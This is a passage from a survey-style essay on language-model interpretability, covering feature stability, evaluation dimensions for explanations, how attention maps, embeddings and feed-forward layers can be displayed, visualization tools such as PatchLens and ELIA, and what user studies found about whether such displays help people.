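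The feature list was also unstable under retraining. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 only if fewer than 20 others can ever exceed its lowest possible value, and only two or three met this condition. On average, 14 features were active, so a list of 20 must often include inactive ones, which makes this result harder to interpret.

Ladner and Althoff attribute the remaining instability largely to GPT-2 itself, which changed its top next-token prediction for 21% of the mildest rewordings. If the model processes the new text differently, an accurate autoencoder should report different features. This weakens the case against the autoencoders, but by an unknown amount. GPT-2's internal calculation may change even when its top prediction doesn't, so it could be processing more than 21% of the rewordings differently. We also can't subtract this effect from the overlap scores, because the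 21% comes from real paraphrases and the scores come from an optimizer's vectors.

A cleaner test would use only real paraphrases that barely change the model's output probabilities, and would compare the change in the features with the change in the model's own vectors. The study gives good reason to check a feature list on several rewordings, but it is only weak evidence that the replacements cause the list to change.

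### Five dimensions, applied to one claim

Barez and colleagues propose judging every explanation on five dimensions, because researchers often report only the measures on which their method does well. The table applies the five dimensions to Shilov and colleagues' claim that six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B promote words beginning with a vowel after "an".

| Dimension | What it covers | Check for this claim |
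| --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether estimated importance matches measured effects | Compare each neuron's estimated importance with the effect of deleting it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Count the texts ending in "an" where deleting the group has a clear effect |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives irrelevant changes | Repeat the search with other texts and reword the words before "an" |
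| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Delete the group, keep only the group, and test unrelated behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Test whether readers who know the label predict the model better |

The existing evidence is strongest on causal validity, because Shilov and colleagues tested both deleting the group and keeping it while deleting nearly all the other neurons in those layers. Barez and colleagues would express such results as two scores:

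$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only}}}{M_{\text{full}}}$$

Let $M$ be the probability that the next word begins with a vowel, and suppose it is 0.90 normally, 0.30 without the group and 0.80 with only the group. Necessity is then 0.67 and sufficiency is 0.89. Any one of the six neurons would have a necessity near zero, because the other five compensate when it is deleted. The faithfulness check has the same problem, so both tests require deleting several neurons at once. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

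Researchers calculate specificity by dividing the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on all tested behaviours, including the target. If deleting the group of neurons has an effect of 2 on texts ending in "an" and 0.1 on each unrelated behaviour, specificity is 0.95 with one unrelated behaviour and 0.69 with nine. The score changes even though the neurons are the same, so two specificity scores are comparable only if researchers tested the same behaviours.

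Stability under rewording has its own score. If $s$ is the effect of deleting the group on each rewording of a text, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{mean}(s^2)}$$

Effects of 3, 2 and 1 on three rewordings give a score of 0.86, while effects of 2, 0 and −2 give 0. Barez and colleagues offer these formulas as a starting point. They admit that thresholds for a good score may be arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources.

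Testing human interpretability requires a separate experiment with people. One group of readers would see the label for the six neurons and another would not, and both would predict what the model writes. For the normal model, the label would probably make no difference, because anyone who knows English expects a vowel after "an". The readers should therefore also predict what happens when the neurons are deleted, since they can't work that out from the rules of English.

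## Presenting tokens, embeddings and blocks to users

Once an explanation has survived its tests, someone has to show it to people who didn't run them. Some parts of a model are much easier to show than others. Suppose that one attention head in GPT-2 distributes its weight at "powers" like this:

| | "Data" | " visualization" | " em" | "powers" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

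Most people can read this row immediately because the columns are the user's own words. The weights are positive and sum to one, so 0.50 means that the head gives half its weight to " em". The row is also specific to this text. A full attention map has one such row for each token.

The other parts lack at least one of these advantages:

| Part | What a display can show | Depends on the text? | What the reader still needs |
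| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token split | The pieces, in order | Yes | What the model makes of the pieces |
| Attention map | A share of weight for each available token | Yes | What the head copied, and whether it mattered |
| Embedding row | 768 numbers without names | No | Other rows to compare it with |
| Feed-forward layer | 3,072 activations per token | Yes | A reliable label for each neuron |

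A token split is as easy to display as an attention map, but it gives no information about meaning. An embedding row contains learned information, but only in relation to other rows, since rotating the whole table would change every number without changing what the model computes. The row is also the same in every text, so it can't explain why the model treats "river bank" and "savings bank" differently. The feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small produce 147,456 activations for the four tokens above. These activations have no fixed total, their effects can cancel, and a reader can't interpret any of them without a label.

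In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that people are more familiar with relations between words than with high-dimensional vectors. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on users.

### Why a flat plot of embeddings distorts

An embedding table is usually shown as a scatter plot with one point per token. Embedding projectors are interactive versions that let users zoom in and select tokens. No flat plot can preserve the distances in an embedding table, even though these plots look like maps.

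Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of $c$ are $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. In the recent models that Jia and colleagues measured, the average cosine between two tokens was about 0.02, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{1.96} = 1.4$. Nearly all pairs were between 1.34 and 1.48 apart. A token and its nearest neighbour were typically 1.0 to 1.2 apart, only a little closer than most pairs.

Three points on a flat page can all be 1.4 apart if they form a triangle, but a fourth point 1.4 from each of them has to lie above the page, like the tip of a pyramid. The most even arrangement of four points on the page is a square, with sides of 1.4 and diagonals of 1.98. A reader would conclude that tokens at opposite corners are less closely related than tokens at neighbouring corners, although all six pairs are equally far apart in the table.

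The distortion grows with the number of points. Suppose a flat plot has $n$ points, the closest two are 1 apart, and the farthest two are $D$ apart. Circles of radius ½ around the points don't overlap, and together they fit in a region that is at most $D+1$ wide in every direction. Such a region has an area of at most $\pi(D+1)^2/4$, and each circle has an area of $\pi/4$, so

$$n \le (D+1)^2, \qquad D \ge \sqrt{n} - 1$$

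In a two-dimensional plot of 100 tokens, the farthest pair must be at least 9 times as far apart as the closest pair, even if all the original distances were equal. For GPT-2's whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the ratio must be at least 223.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to make these plots, keeps the two directions in which the plotted points vary most. For $n$ equidistant points, all $n-1$ directions vary equally, so the plot keeps $2/(n-1)$ of the variation, which is two thirds for four points and about 2% for 100. Real tokens aren't exactly equidistant, so the share is usually higher. Anyone who shows a PCA plot should state the share it keeps.

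PCA can shrink the distances between tokens but never enlarges them. If two tokens are far apart in the plot, they are at least that far apart in the embedding table, but two tokens that overlap in the plot may be far apart in the table. This isn't guaranteed for methods such as t-SNE, which rearrange the points to keep neighbours together. PCA also computes its directions from the words in the plot, so adding twenty country names can move the points for two animals that were already there.

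An embedding projector is most useful when it also lists the selected token's nearest neighbours, calculated from all the coordinates. The user can then select tokens on the plot and use the list to judge which other tokens are close to them.

### Is an attention map an explanation?

GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 blocks, so it produces 144 attention maps for a single prompt. If each head's largest weight fell at random on one of ten tokens, any given token would get the largest weight in about 14 maps. A map that highlights the expected word is therefore weak evidence unless the explainer chose the head before looking at the maps. Averaging the maps doesn't solve the problem, because a head that puts all its weight on one word adds only 0.007 to that word's average weight.

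The weights also leave out what the head copies. In this invented example, the head adds up one vector from each token, scaled by the token's weight:

| Token | Weight | Length of the vector before weighting | Length after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The" | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "cat" | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| "sat" | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The attention map would highlight "The", although most of what the head adds comes from "cat". If two tokens supplied identical vectors, moving weight from one to the other would change the map without changing the head's output or the model's answer.

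In 2019, Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that year with *Attention is not not Explanation*, in which they reject the blanket conclusion that attention is not explanation but do not claim that attention always explains an output. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, count this debate among the reasons that researchers turned to interventions.

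Much of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. An attention map accurately shows where a head put its weight. Whether that weight mattered is a separate claim, which holds in some cases and not in others. When Busigin and Pinter swapped attention weights between successful and failed word splits in Llama2-7B, almost nothing changed. But in Gao and colleagues' sparse model, attending to the opening quotation mark is a step in the tested circuit that closes the quotation.

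Abdelhalim and colleagues give another reason for caution. They inspected attention maps to study how models relate a specific word such as "Labradoodle" to a general one such as "dog". As a check, they shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, and they report that the maps still looked linguistically structured.

They give no figures for this test and don't say how they judged the maps, so it is weaker evidence than their shuffled word properties. The result is still easy to believe, because many heads favour nearby positions whatever the words are, and neighbouring words are often grammatically related. A head that always attends to the previous token will link "the" to many nouns without any knowledge of grammar. A better test would mix unlabelled maps from normal and shuffled runs and ask people to pick out the normal ones.

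A map can be readable even if it doesn't involve the model at all. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the IT company Infosys that is meant to show how important each word in a prompt is to a generative AI system. The tool looks up each word's vector in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, adds the vectors together, and measures how much the sum changes when it leaves out a word. In their example, "The AI system processes natural language effectively", "AI" scores 10.60 and "The" scores 0.0018.

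The basic calculation never runs the model whose behaviour it is meant to explain, so the map would be the same for GPT-2 and for any current model. Since a sum doesn't depend on order, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would also get the same scores. A reader couldn't detect either problem by looking at the map.

### Drawing feed-forward effects into the map

Kobayashi and colleagues tried to include more of the block in the readable format of an attention map. The vector entering a feed-forward layer already mixes information from several tokens, and the layer can change the proportions even though it doesn't move information between positions. Suppose a vector contains 3 units from word A in one direction and 1 unit from word B in another. If the layer multiplies the first direction by 0.1 and the second by 5, A's contribution falls to 0.3 and B's rises to 5.

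To draw this, the researchers had to divide each neuron's activation among the tokens. Token $j$ contributes $s_j$ to the neuron's input, and the contributions sum to $S$. The activation $g(S)$ usually differs from the sum of the separate values $g(s_j)$. For example, if $g$ sets negative numbers to zero and two tokens contribute 3 and −1, the activation is 2, but applying $g$ to each contribution gives 3 + 0 = 3.

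They solved this with integrated gradients, a method that raises all the contributions together from zero to their full size and adds up each one's effect along the way. Because the activation depends only on the sum and $g(0) = 0$, the result has a simple form:

$$\text{share}_j = s_j\,\frac{g(S)}{S}$$

In the example, the shares are 3 and −1, which correctly add up to 2. Multiplying the shares by the neurons' output vectors gives one vector for each token, and the length of that vector is the token's value in the new map.

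The researchers calculated such maps for 11 models in the BERT family and for two small models that predict the next token, GPT-2 and OPT. They measured how much a component changed a map as 1 minus the rank correlation between the old and new maps, so 0 means the order of the values stayed the same. The feed-forward layer changed the maps by an average of 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2.

In the first block of GPT-2, the token pairs whose connection grew most included "stud" and "ies", and "begin" and "ning". This fits the evidence that early feed-forward layers help combine fragments into words. Later blocks strengthened links within phrases, such as "among" and "others", and between repeated words. One researcher sorted the top 50 pairs in each layer into categories by hand, so the proportions depend on that person's judgement. In BERT-base, the effect correlated only weakly (0.06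 to 0.14) with how often two tokens occur together.

Much of the change disappeared in the next steps. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward layer was more than twice as long as the layer's output, so adding the two brought the map back towards its earlier form. Normalization then shrank a few coordinates in which the feed-forward output was unusually large. When the researchers ignored the 1% of coordinates that normalization shrinks most, the feed-forward layer's average effect on the map fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2. A map drawn directly after the feed-forward layer therefore shows more change than reaches the next block.

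Feed-forward layers can do more than this map shows, because it measures only how much of a vector comes from each token. If a layer responds to "France" by adding information about Paris, the map may show a larger contribution from "France", but it won't show "Paris". Users often want to know what the layer added, so this kind of map needs a lens reading or a list of labelled neurons beside it.

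### Tools that give the other parts a picture

Transformer Explainer, a teaching tool by Cho and colleagues that runs GPT-2 in a browser, draws the data as coloured bands that flow through the model. The user sees one block and one attention head at a time, with the other heads stacked behind it. Clicking the attention layer opens a grid that fills in step by step, and the user can hover over any cell to read its value.

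An embedding, by contrast, appears as a vertical bar that reveals a strip of coloured cells, and the feed-forward layer appears as a band that widens and narrows again. Cho and colleagues describe these strips as illustrative symbols. The strips help users learn the architecture by showing how large the vectors are and where they go, but they don't show what the vectors represent.

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built *PatchLens* for people without a background in AI research. It displays a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer, and each cell shows the word that the logit lens decodes from the vector at that token and layer. Users can also drag a cell from one prompt's grid to another's to patch in its vector. In the paper's example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but copying in one layer-20 vector from a prompt about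 the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris".

This lets users test whether the model uses what they have just read, though only for one vector and one pair of prompts. The grid's readings are also poor in early layers because it uses the logit lens. Lincroft and colleagues accepted this because using the Jacobian lens instead would require fitting it for each model.

For feed-forward layers, the usual display is a feature page like those on Neuronpedia, with a label, the texts that activate the feature most, and sometimes a control for strengthening it. A good page also lets the user try new text, which can reveal behavior that the list of top texts might not. In an example from *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring the features of sparse autoencoders, a user investigating superheroes found a feature close to the one for superhero names. In the user's tests, this feature responded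 to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to a traditional hero such as Hercules.

Tools can also describe a display in sentences. ELIA, a web application by Eidt and Feldhus, sends its charts and a summary of the underlying data to a second model, which writes an explanation. A checking program then breaks the explanation into claims and compares them with the data. It confirmed between 87% and 100% of claims, depending on the type of chart.

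But this check sometimes accepts unsupported explanations. In one case, the program marked as verified an explanation that high activations suggest the model is strongly confident in its answer. The stated reason was that late layers combine information to produce the output, but a model can do this and still give several answers similar probabilities. The sentences from natural language autoencoders have a related weakness, because they can contain false details even when the reconstruction is good. Users have more trouble checking sentences than any other format, although most find sentences the easiest to read.

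### What user studies found

The best evidence on whether pictures help people comes from studies of image models that asked users to predict what the model would do. These studies usually tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most influenced the output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the maps helped people notice some features the model was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

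*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) tested attention maps from a model that answers questions about images. Participants judged whether the model would answer correctly. They were right 57.18% of the time without the maps and 56.87% with them. They tended to expect a correct answer whenever the map highlighted a relevant part of the image, but the model could attend to that part and still answer wrongly.

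*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,150 participants in which one group saw maps that carried no information about the classifier. This group became worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than people who saw no explanation. That is a good reason to worry about tools like VISTA, whose map also doesn't depend on the model, although nobody has repeated the experiment with VISTA.

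Studies of language models have mostly measured outcomes such as what users know about these models in general or how clear they find a display. Cho and colleagues report that, in a study with 90 participants, their tool improved understanding more than a blog post or a video did. Lincroft and colleagues then compared the same tool with PatchLens in a study of 61 people without formal training in AI.

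| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average score on 13 questions | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Mentioned jargon or missing background knowledge | 10% | 45% |
| Mentioned trouble with the controls | 35% | 10% |

It is unclear from the scores which tool taught people more, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 points in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. One question also used the term "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had taught. The difference in mental demand is clearer. Being able to run experiments seems to have encouraged people to try their own examples, though the PatchLens tutorial also gave them 18 prompts to imitate.

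PatchLens users scored lower than the other group but rated their own understanding slightly higher. People can feel able to explain a model when they can't, although the difference in ratings here was small enough to be chance.

ELIA comes closest to comparing a grid over words with a plot of vectors. Eidt and Feldhus asked 18 computer science students to rate its displays from 1 to 5. A three-dimensional PCA plot received a median of 5 for clarity. A heatmap of how much each input token influenced each output token received a median of 3 for ease of use, the lowest rating in the study.

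This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that grids over the user's own words are easy to read. The heatmap showed influence scores, not attention weights, and the students rated the two displays on different questions. The plot's points were the user's prompt and groups of prompts with names such as "country capitals", which are much easier to interpret than token embeddings. A plot can also be clear and still distort distances, even in three dimensions, because five points can't all be the same distance apart in three-dimensional space.

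The students' comprehension scores are also weak evidence. Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly and experts 100%, which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that ELIA reduced the gap between them. But scores this high may mean that the questions were easy, and the study had no comparison group without the written explanations.

Not everyone is used to reading heatmaps. Before building PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop with 13 philosophy graduate students, ten of whom said they were only slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps. The participants struggled to connect a grid of lens readings with the model's layers, even though the cells contained words.

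None of these studies had people do the same task with both an attention map and a display of token embeddings from the same model. The claim that attention is easier to show therefore rests on structural reasons: the map's axes are familiar words, its weights are shares of a whole, and it describes the text at hand. These are good reasons, but a direct comparison could still show that the advantage is small, or that users understand the map easily and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

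### What to show to whom

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues point out in *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) that the value of an explanation depends on what its audience needs. The studies above included few professionals, so the following advice is based mainly on the known limits of the methods.

A developer trying to fix an error needs the exact token IDs, the layer and position of the suspected component, and the change in output from altering it. A chart of that change should include the effect of altering random components of the same kind. Attention maps and feature labels can help the developer decide what to alter next. The effect has been shown only for the prompts tested, and other components may compensate when the developer removes the suspected one.

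An auditor needs coverage more than a striking example. The report should list each claim with the test behind it, the number of prompts on which the test succeeded, and the prompts for which the method found no explanation. If it includes a graph or a plot, it should say how many others the explainer looked at and how they chose this one. If it says that the search found no deceptive or dangerous step, it should say right beside that statement that the method could easily have missed one.

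For a lay user, it is usually best to show a single change that makes a visible difference. Suppose a chatbot built on Llama 3.1 gets the sum of two long numbers wrong. The display could show how the tokenizer grouped the digits, then run the same sum with the digits grouped from the right. If the answer becomes correct, the user sees a cause without having to learn about vectors or neurons. Lincroft and colleagues argue that a caveat has to appear in the same place as the result, because people won't connect the two otherwise. In this example, one sentence under the second answer would be enough: "The grouping of the digits affected this answer, but other sums can go wrong for other reasons."
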